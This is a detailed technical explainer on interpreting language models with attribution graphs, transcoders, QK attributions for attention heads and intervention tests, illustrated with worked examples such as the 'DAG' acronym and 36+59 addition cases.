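Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to sum to one. With these numbers in a matrix $A$ (rows for targets, columns for sources), $A^2$ contains all the two-step paths, $A^3$ all the three-step paths, and so on. The total is

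$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Each entry of $B$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths between two nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its edge weights. The row for an output node gives every other node's influence on it. If the graph has several output nodes, the method averages their rows, weighting each by its token's probability.

In an example graph, an output node gets 0.75 of its input from feature $f$ and 0.25 from an error node. Feature $f$ gets 0.8 of its input from a token and 0.2 from a second error node.

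| Source | Path to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature $f$ | direct | 0.75 |
| Token | through $f$: 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Error node at the output | direct | 0.25 |
| Error node at $f$ | through $f$: 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.15 |

The token's influence is 0.60, and the two error nodes have a combined influence of 0.40. These sum to one because every path starts at one of these three nodes, which have no inputs. The feature's 0.75 is not added to the total because the feature only passes on what it receives.

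The algorithm then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps as many of the top ones as it can without their share of the total exceeding a threshold, 0.8 by default. Here the influences sum to 1.75. The feature and the token make up 77% of that, and adding the next node would bring the share to 91%, so the algorithm keeps only those two and drops both error nodes. It then ranks the remaining edges by their normalised weight times the influence of their target, and prunes them with a threshold of 0.98. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

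Because the method uses absolute values, a node that lowers the logit gets the same influence as one that raises it by the same amount. If the raw edges into the output were +3 from the feature and −1 from the error node, the influences would still be 0.75 and 0.25. Influence helps the reader choose which nodes to examine, but the reader needs the signed edges to see what each one does.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the total influence of the tokens, 0.60 in the example. The completeness score gives partial credit, by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. Here it would be between 0.75 and 0.80, since those are the shares for the output and the feature. After pruning, the nodes that the algorithm dropped count as errors too. On a prompt about an invented security group, the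 trade-off was:

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes adds 0.12 to the score, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. A person can read the default graph in one sitting, but nearly a third of the weighted input to its important nodes is unexplained.

The replacement score depends more on the choice of transcoder than the completeness score does. For one prompt that the model completes with "telephone", CLT and per-layer graphs had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Path length probably explains much of this gap. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps but only 41% after four.

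An analyst who trains new transcoders can make graphs smaller by training for fewer active features or by pruning more. Lindsey and colleagues tested combinations of the two on GPT-2 and found that using both works better than using either alone. They recommend training with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

### Reading the graph for "DAG"

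The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Since the organisation is invented, the model can't have memorised its acronym.

A reader starts at the output node for "DAG" and looks at the strongest edges into it. Clicking on a node shows its inputs and outputs, along with the feature's page. Features near the output tend to be easy to label because they promote particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues use the labels "say DAG" and "say DA_" here, where the underscore stands for any letter. The features one step further back are each for a single letter in a particular position, such as "say D_" and "say _A".

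The edges into the letter features come from other positions in the prompt, so they must run through the OV circuits of attention heads. They lead back to features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and from there to the tokens. Features that respond to one word are also easy to label. Features in the middle layers are usually harder to label, and an analyst may need to examine their connections as well as their example texts. Some features in this graph represent being inside an acronym, or inside one that starts with N, and they also raise the logit of "DAG".

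The word features also have direct edges to the output, which represent effects that heads carry there without another MLP layer in between. "National" has little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain.

Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore group them into one supernode. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

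The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average. Let $x_t$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes from outside its own supernode $T$, and let $A'$ be the edges after normalisation. The edge from supernode $S$ to $T$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{t\in T} x_t \sum_{s\in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t\in T} x_t}$$

Suppose $T$ has two features. The first gets all its input from outside $T$, including 0.6 from $S$. The second gets 0.5 of its input from the first and 0.2 from $S$. The weight of the edge from $S$ to $T$ is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5 ≈ 0.47. The second feature counts for less in this average because it partly repeats the first.

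To test their reading of the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of one supernode at a time in the original model. Reversing the features for a word weakened the letter features that depend on it, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer. That supernode contains a single feature, compared with six for "say D_", and it acts through "say DA_". Setting it to −5 times its original value, instead of −1, had a larger effect.

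The method computes the nodes and edges, but the analyst chooses the output token to trace, the pruning threshold, the labels, the supernodes and the nodes to draw. Two careful analysts could therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave out some nodes that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem" in addition prompts. They didn't measure how much of the answer their simplified diagrams account for, or how coherent their supernodes are.

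Ameisen and colleagues also tried to form supernodes automatically, by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label the features and then group them. Its tests cover one model and 15 graphs that people had already annotated. The grouping ignores each feature's layer, position and edges. Ignoring the edges is a gap, because shared connections were part of the reason for grouping the three "Digital" features.

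Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning features both by hand and with a fixed rule, using prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". They first labelled and grouped features in some of the graphs by hand. For the full set, they counted a feature as planning-related if it was active on the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least 5 of the 10 texts that activated it most. The rule found features similar to those found by hand. Anyone can apply such a rule to hundreds of graphs and check the result, but writing the rule requires already knowing what to look for.

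### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The second case is the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The analyst can use the plots of each feature's activity over all 10,000 addition problems. A diagonal stripe means the feature depends on the sum, and a regular grid means it depends on the final digits.

The graph has several parallel paths. One handles the ones digit. In it, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths handle magnitude with varying precision. For example, features for "about 30" and "about 59" contribute to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the paths activate a feature for sums ending in 95. This works because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

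Ameisen and colleagues call "_6 + _9" a lookup-table feature, because it stores the result for one combination of inputs. The model needs such features because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. A feature's pre-activation adds a contribution from each number, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

Both sides contain the same four contributions. If a "sum is 5" feature fires on 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is more than twice the threshold, so at least one term on the right must also be above the threshold. The feature therefore wrongly fires on 1+3 or 2+4. A lookup-table feature avoids this because it only has to detect that two things are present together, like the neuron that fired when "in" followed "keep". A later feature can then collect all the combinations that give the same sum.

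The interventions again reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the ones-digit features for either number suppressed the whole ones-digit path and left the magnitude path mostly intact. Reversing the low-precision features for either number did the opposite. When the "ends in 6" features were reversed, the model answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The interventions support the separation into two paths, but not the idea that the model uses the remaining digit twice.

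Reversing the "_6 + _9" feature spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, and reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely. The 18-layer model has similar but less precise groups of features, and it gets 98.6% of these sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently. They found that models represent numbers along a helix and appear to add them with trigonometric operations. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts complementary, because their features look like high- and low-precision versions of the same calculation. Lindsey and colleagues are more critical, arguing that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate lookup-table features, since training rewards keeping information but not its shape. If they are right, the lookup table may partly be a product of the transcoder. The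 interventions don't settle this, because a model that used a helix could also have separable signals for the ones digit and the magnitude.

### Weights that hold across prompts

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as execution traces. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. For a more general picture, Ameisen and colleagues look at the part of each edge that doesn't depend on the prompt. When two features communicate at the same position and no head is involved, the edge is the source's activation times a fixed virtual weight:

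$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}\Big\rangle$$

The researchers can compute these global weights for every pair of features without running the model, but many of the weights are meaningless. As in superposition, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so almost every pair has some connection. This interference is harmless if the two features are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a "say a game name" feature, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

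Interference also affects large weights. The researchers took 1,000 features from their addition graphs and checked all their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that never fired together in this sample. Some of these pairs may fire together on other text.

One remedy is to study a narrow domain. For addition, keeping only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums left connections that mostly made sense. For instance, features for sums ending in 5 get input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". These weights show the same steps as the graph for 36 + 59, but for sums in general.

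The other remedy is to scale each weight by how often the two features are active together. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

where the averages run over a large sample of text. Take a sample of four tokens in which the source is active only on the first, with a value of 2:

| Target | Activations on the four tokens | $V$ | Scaling factor | TWERA |
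|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 0, 0, 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.9 | 0 / 0.75 = 0 | 0 |

The weight to Q is larger, but the two features never fire together, so the correction removes it. Ranking by TWERA made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable.

The correction gives high scores to some pairs with extremely small virtual weights only because they fire together so often. It also handles inhibition badly. If the source kept Q from firing on the first token, its weight would be negative and important, but TWERA would still be zero. Neither version includes connections through attention heads, which carried the word features to the answer in the "DAG" graph.

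### Tools

The most widely used open implementation is circuit-tracer, a Python library by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) introduced it together with an interface on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. The library computes and prunes graphs, displays them in the interface that Ameisen and colleagues designed, and lets users intervene on features.

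In one demonstration, Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma-2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a group of Texas features in the graph. They multiplied these by −4 and set California features to 10 times their value on a similar prompt about Oakland. The top answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%).

The library needs a transcoder for every MLP layer, and this limits which models people can study. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists these ready-made sets:

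| Type | Models |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-3 from 0.6B to 14B, Gemma-3 from 270M to 27B |
| CLTs | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B, GPT-OSS 20B |

Gemma-3 requires a second backend built on nnsight. This backend is slower and still experimental. The package on PyPI comes from a fork, while Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, maintains the official version.

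Memory is the other main constraint. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. By default, the library traces back from the 10 most likely tokens, or from fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. It includes at most 7,500 feature nodes. With about a hundred active features per token, a prompt of 75 tokens would reach that limit, so the graph of a long document has to leave some active features out.

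Decode Research's *Releases* reports that since February 2026, analysts can trace back from the difference between two logits, such as "Mary" minus "John", which leaves out whatever raises both names equally. It also reports that in January 2026 the developers fixed a bug that had inflated the error nodes for skip transcoders, which include an extra linear connection from input to output. Earlier graphs that use these transcoders for Llama-3.2 1B or Gemma-3 may therefore show too much unexplained input.

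Neuronpedia runs circuit-tracer in the browser, so users don't need to install anything or write code. Hanna and colleagues list Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B as the models it supports. Users can pin nodes, group them into supernodes and share the result as a link. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other tools.

The site also labels features automatically. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a method that shows a language model the tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that follow its strongest activations. The method labelled one feature "say 8", which the older method had labelled "citation numbers". Lin warns that the new method may miss subtle patterns over longer texts, so an analyst should treat its labels as a starting point. Lin, Chanin and Hanna added graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026 (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/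 Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

For researchers who train their own CLT, CLT-Forge also provides automatic labels and a simpler interface, and it uses circuit-tracer to compute the graphs. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are higher than those for the "telephone" graph, but they come from different models and prompts, so they don't show that the transcoders are better. The library's developers also tried training directly for the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

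None of these tools combines graphs from many prompts into one account of a task. Hanna and colleagues call this an open problem and think solving it may also require faster ways to label features and form supernodes.

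## Explaining why a head attends where it does

An attribution graph with frozen attention shows what a head moved from one token to another, but not why it attended there. The paper that introduced these graphs gives two prompts for which the graph omits the main step. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but this shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier in the text. It doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than one of the many others.

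The other prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this back to the token "B" in the list of options. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, which an analyst would most want to know.

Freezing attention patterns also hides which heads carried an edge, because each edge sums every route through every head. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a method that recovers both which heads carried an edge and why they attended where they did. Many attribution graphs still don't use it. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, treats attention as constant and leaves explaining why the model attends where it does to future work.

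### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before the softmax, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$. This is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two stream vectors when the other stays fixed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the residual stream writes each vector as a sum of features, plus a bias $b$ and an error $e$:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_m d_m + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n a'_n d_n + b + e_j$$

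Here $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, and $a_m$ and $a'_m$ are its activations at the two positions. Multiplying out gives

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, a'_n\; d_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_n \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Each is the contribution of one query-side feature paired with one key-side feature, and they add up exactly to the score.

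Kamath and colleagues also used a version of the first prompt in which the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text breaks off after the second "Mary". Haiku completes it with "Sue". Suppose two features are active at the second "Mary" and three at "Sue", with their activations in brackets. The table shows $a_m a'_n\, d_m^{\top} W_{QK} d_n$ for each pair (the numbers are invented):

| Query feature | Key: "token after 'Mary'" (1.5) | Key: "name of aunt or uncle" (2) | Key: "Sue" (3) | Total |
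|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| "name of aunt or uncle" (1) | 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 4.3 |

Two feature pairs supply 4.2 of the total score of 4.3. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku, where the "Mary" pair and the "aunt or uncle" pair each raised the score and the cross terms were weak. The head therefore checks at least two things independently. The row and column totals resemble the query and key intensities in the 2021 plots but don't show which features interact.

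A real attention score has far more terms. If about 100 features are active at each position, one head's score for a single pair of tokens has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features. The last token of a 50-token prompt can attend to 50 positions, which makes 500,000 terms per head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Sorting the terms by size helps only if a few of them account for most of the score.

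One way to avoid this growth is to train features in matched pairs, so that query feature 1 interacts only with key feature 1, and so on. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried this in *Progress on Attention*, calling it QK diagonalization. When each feature read only one direction, the method couldn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't improve it.

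Another option is to split the weights instead of the stream. A singular value decomposition writes $W_{QK}$ as a sum of rank-one matrices, so a head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 terms per score. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that in a toy model, a few of these terms dominated only when the tokens contained a pair of features the head responds to. In Pythia heads involved in the indirect-object task, the scores generally became easier to split this way during training. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes ACC++, which searches for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend and traces whole circuits from a single run of the model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also avoids SAEs and finds small subspaces in which keys and queries match on a semantic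 category. These methods produce shorter lists, but an analyst has to work out what each direction means, whereas SAE features come with example texts.

QK attributions explain an attention score but not the resulting attention weight, which also depends on the scores of other tokens. If another token in the prompt also scored 4.3, it would get as much attention as "Sue", and the table above would look the same. The method can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but an analyst has to find the important competing tokens by hand.

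### Crediting heads for an edge

Knowing why a head attended where it did is useful only if the head contributed to the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute head loadings, the share of each graph edge that each head carried. Head loadings are hard to compute in a graph of transcoder features because an edge can skip many layers, and the number of routes through the heads in between grows exponentially with the number of layers skipped, as in a path expansion.

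Their solution is to put SAE features at every layer of the residual stream and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. The part of an edge that runs through attention is then

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts}$$

where $s$ is the source feature, $t$ the target, $v$ a feature's direction and $A^h_{ts}$ the attention from the target's position to the source's. Each term is one head's loading. If the activations are 3 and 2 and two heads both have a value of 0.5 in the brackets, a head with an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4 and one with a weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.3. The analyst looks up the QK attributions of the heads with the largest loadings.

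A drawback of switching to SAEs is that they don't make the path through each MLP layer linear, as transcoders did. These edges are therefore gradient estimates that may hold only very close to the prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping the transcoders and adding attention features to the graph, but errors built up across the layers until error nodes dominated.

### What the attributions showed

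For "Aunt Sally", the edges into "say Sally" ran through a small set of heads. Their attention scores came partly from a search for any name and partly from a search for names of aunts or uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as following "Aunt" by matching first names to the titles before them. This is the two-step induction mechanism found in small models, but it matches categories instead of exact tokens.

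To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the important heads computed their attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads start attending when the first ones stop. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

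On the multiple-choice question, the heads matched "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. They tended somewhat to attend to correct answers in any text, and more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. Experiments that suppressed these features on B and injected them into A or C supported this account. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war contribute to the "correct answer" features, but error nodes hide the steps between the tokens.

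Haiku's answer to "The color of a banana is yellow?" depends more on which heads attend than on what they read. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they clash. They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Both sets read fairly generic features of "banana", but the first set's output marks the property as plausible and the second's marks the statement as discordant. On the "yellow" prompt, replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. Because both sets read similar features, a graph that sums over heads would show similar sources for opposite answers.

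Each of these explanations covers a single prompt, and a head may do other things on other prompts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting one head across many texts, to re-examine the head that selects answers. None of the head's strongest examples was a multiple-choice question, and it also helped to label sentiment and keep track of speakers in a dialogue. The researchers' best guess is that these are all one general behaviour, attending to whatever the model has marked as relevant, but they aren't fully convinced.

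Another head attends from the second part of a year to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. QK attributions on single examples suggested that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested every year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attributions nor the attention plots had shown.

In one case, though, the attributions explained an attention pattern that made no sense from the tokens alone. A head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The feature pair with the largest attribution was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature, which an earlier head had written onto "a" after reading the name of a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues had already found that this head picks out places that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 test sentences that placed five cities in one country when one of them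 was foreign, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Behaviours spread over several heads

QK attributions analyse one head at a time, which could mislead if attention behaviours don't correspond to single heads. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model spreads one behaviour over several heads, each of which also takes part in others, much as it may spread features over neurons. A single head's attention pattern would then mix several behaviours and show only part of each.

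Jermyn and colleagues tested this with multi-token transcoders. Each feature reads from a source token and writes to a destination token, using a fixed mixture of the model's attention patterns to move information between them. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers took this as moderate evidence for superposition.

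In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Lorsa, a replacement for the whole attention layer. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 original heads in each layer with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active on each token. Each small head writes in only one direction. About a quarter of the learned heads each corresponded to several original heads. For example, a learned head that predicts a repeated "you" was split almost equally between two original heads.

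That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because both of the original heads are induction heads and can be understood individually. Luger and colleagues want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. In May 2026 they wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They also note that a head can have several unrelated functions without superposition. Unlike a neuron, a head writes in many directions, so later layers can distinguish its functions without using the outputs of other heads.

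The main ways of learning better units differ in where they get their attention patterns:

| Method | Source of the attention pattern | Can it explain why a unit attends? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention outputs | The model's heads, in proportions that vary by prompt | No |
| Multi-token transcoder | A fixed mixture of the model's patterns for each feature | No |
| Lorsa | New query and key weights, shared by groups of units | Yes, for the learned unit |

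Lorsa can produce neat explanations. For "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three of its units carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. But because Lorsa learns its own query and key weights, its units may attend to a token for different reasons than the model does. He and colleagues also couldn't shrink the query and key dimensions without a significant loss of accuracy, so the matching step remains complicated even when the output is simple. And since every unit in the table writes in one direction, a broad behaviour such as copying any repeated word is split across many units.

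Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with Lorsa units as nodes. Without writing any code, an analyst can select a unit to see which query and key features contributed most to its attention, both individually and in pairs.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the model's weight matrices, rather than its activations, into rank-one pieces. They train the pieces so that only a few matter on any input and the rest can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, they report attention pieces that span several heads and together perform interpretable computations. They suggest this may be the first satisfying decomposition of such computations. The pieces add up to the model's own weights, with a small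 remainder, which answers part of the objection to Lorsa. However, the method has yet to be shown on a model close to the size of Haiku.

### Training for sparser attention

A model with fewer attention connections has fewer of them to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned existing models to close most of these connections. They gave each one a gate that is either open or shut:

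$$g_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{weight}_{ij} = g_{ij}\,\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the match between query and key into a probability that the gate is open. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near a target. Because the gate acts after the softmax, a head can close every gate and move no information, whereas an ordinary head must always attend to some position.

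The sparse versions of GPT-2 and OLMo-7B kept 0.22% and 0.44% of their attention connections. Their target losses were 3.50 and 2.29, slightly above the originals' 3.48 and 2.25. Accounting for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right letter on a copying task took 61 heads in the original and 9 in the sparse version. In attribution graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens within heads and 3.4 times fewer heads. Computing these attributions took minutes per graph instead of hours.

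For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on "small", compared with more than forty in the original. These heads' keys depended on features for "opposite" and "large". Draye and colleagues say this agrees with the results for Haiku, but it matches them only loosely. On a similar prompt in French, suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made Haiku produce synonyms of "small" instead of "large".

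The larger difficulty is that the sparse model is a different model from the original. Draye and colleagues add a training term that keeps its predictions close to the original's, but two models can produce the same predictions in different ways. The nine heads are therefore a hypothesis about how the original GPT-2 copies a letter, to be tested on that model.

### When attention is the crux

Three signs suggest that the main step happens in attention. The first is that the strongest path in the graph is a direct edge from an earlier word to the same word in the output, when the prompt contains other words the model could have copied. This is the case for both "Aunt Sally" and the multiple-choice question. The second is that two prompts have opposite answers but nearly the same source features, as in the banana example. The third is that changing a word changes the answer, even though the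 word has little influence in the graph. The word may be acting through queries or keys, which the graph doesn't include because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

Swapping attention patterns between two prompts directly tests whether an answer depends on them. For the question about the war, a second version exchanges 1776 and 1945, so that the right answer is "A". Both versions must split into the same number of tokens. The model then runs on the second version with the attention patterns saved from the first. If it still answers "B", the choice depends on where the heads attend. If it answers "A", the information about the right year reached the output through what the heads moved.

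This check covers all the heads at once. For a narrower test, the analyst can swap the patterns of only the heads with high loadings, or change a single feature where those heads compute their queries or keys, as Kamath and colleagues did with "name of aunt or uncle". If the model's answer doesn't change, other heads may have compensated, so the analyst should repeat the test with the other heads' patterns frozen before ruling the mechanism out.

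## Checking an attribution graph against the model

The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original on the prompt it was built for, so the match is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Even a transcoder with random, untrained weights would produce a match, because the error terms would correct for everything its features failed to explain, which would be almost all of the original's computation.

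Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as how closely the replacement model and the original model agree when both are perturbed. An analyst therefore needs both scores computed from the graph, which measure how much the transcoder misses, and interventions on the original model, which test whether the remaining connections are right.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Let $I_n$ be the influence of node $n$ on the output, with the output itself counting as 1, and let $\epsilon_t$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes. Before pruning, the two scores are

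$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{tokens}} I_n, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\epsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

where $t$ runs over the nodes that have inputs. For the small example graph in the section on pruning, completeness is (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8) / 1.75 = 0.77, compared with a replacement score of 0.60. The replacement score is lower because it counts only influence that reaches all the way back to the prompt, whereas completeness gives each node credit for its own inputs.

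For the prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the replacement score is 0.61 for the CLT graph and 0.37 for the per-layer graph. This means that 39% of the influence in the CLT graph starts at error nodes, compared with 63% in the per-layer graph. The completeness scores differ much less, at 0.80 and 0.78.

Both scores measure only how much the transcoder leaves unexplained. A transcoder that reproduced every MLP output by the wrong method would have no errors and would score 1 on both. The replacement score can also differ from other measures of quality. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders end to end, the replacement model's predictions moved closer to the original model's, but the replacement score did not improve.

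### Constrained patching

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature in the original model and measure the effect on later features and the output. This is awkward for cross-layer features because they write to several layers. Suppose a feature writes to the MLP outputs of layers 1 and 2, and layer 2 in the original model reads layer 1's output. If experimenters remove the feature's contribution at layer 1, let layer 2 respond, and then remove the feature's contribution at layer 2, they count part of the change twice.

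Constrained patching avoids this by fixing the MLP outputs in advance:

1. Run the model normally and save its MLP outputs $y^\ell$, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a range of layers and a factor $M$. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, compute a new MLP output in which feature $s$ has $M$ times its original activation $a_s$:

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$$

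3. Run the model again with these outputs in place and the saved attention patterns. Only the MLP layers after the range can respond.

With $M = -1$, the feature takes the negative of its original activation. If it originally contributed 2 to one coordinate at layer 1 and 3 at layer 2, it now contributes −2 and −3. If the original outputs there were 5 and 7, the new outputs are 5 − 4 = 1 and 7 − 6 = 1. To patch a supernode, the experimenter adds up the changes for all its features.

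The result depends on where the range ends. In the "DAG" graph, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through letter features in layer 13 and beyond. Extending the range at first strengthens the effect, because it includes more of what the "Analytics" features write. Extending it past layer 13 starts to fix the outputs of the layers that should respond, so the effect shrinks. The researchers observed this rise and fall, which supports the graph's placement of the intermediate steps.

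Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range as it goes. This includes more of a feature's indirect effects, but each round of encoding and decoding adds errors.

### Why positive results come easily

Several of these choices make it more likely that an experiment will agree with the graph. Most importantly, a test of a direct edge can hardly fail, because the edge is a linear effect through fixed weights and the experiment uses the same weights and attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues say that confirmation is guaranteed if the range ends at the layer where the target feature reads. If a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a token's logit, changing A tests only the claims about C and the token.

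The interventions are also strong. The researchers usually reverse a whole supernode at once, which changes each feature twice as much as switching it off would. They often had to use negative values because setting features to zero did not meaningfully change the prediction. In the acronym tests, they chose for each supernode the range with the largest effect on the logit, which tends to make the results look impressive even if the typical effect is modest. Holding attention fixed also prevents heads from responding by attending elsewhere.

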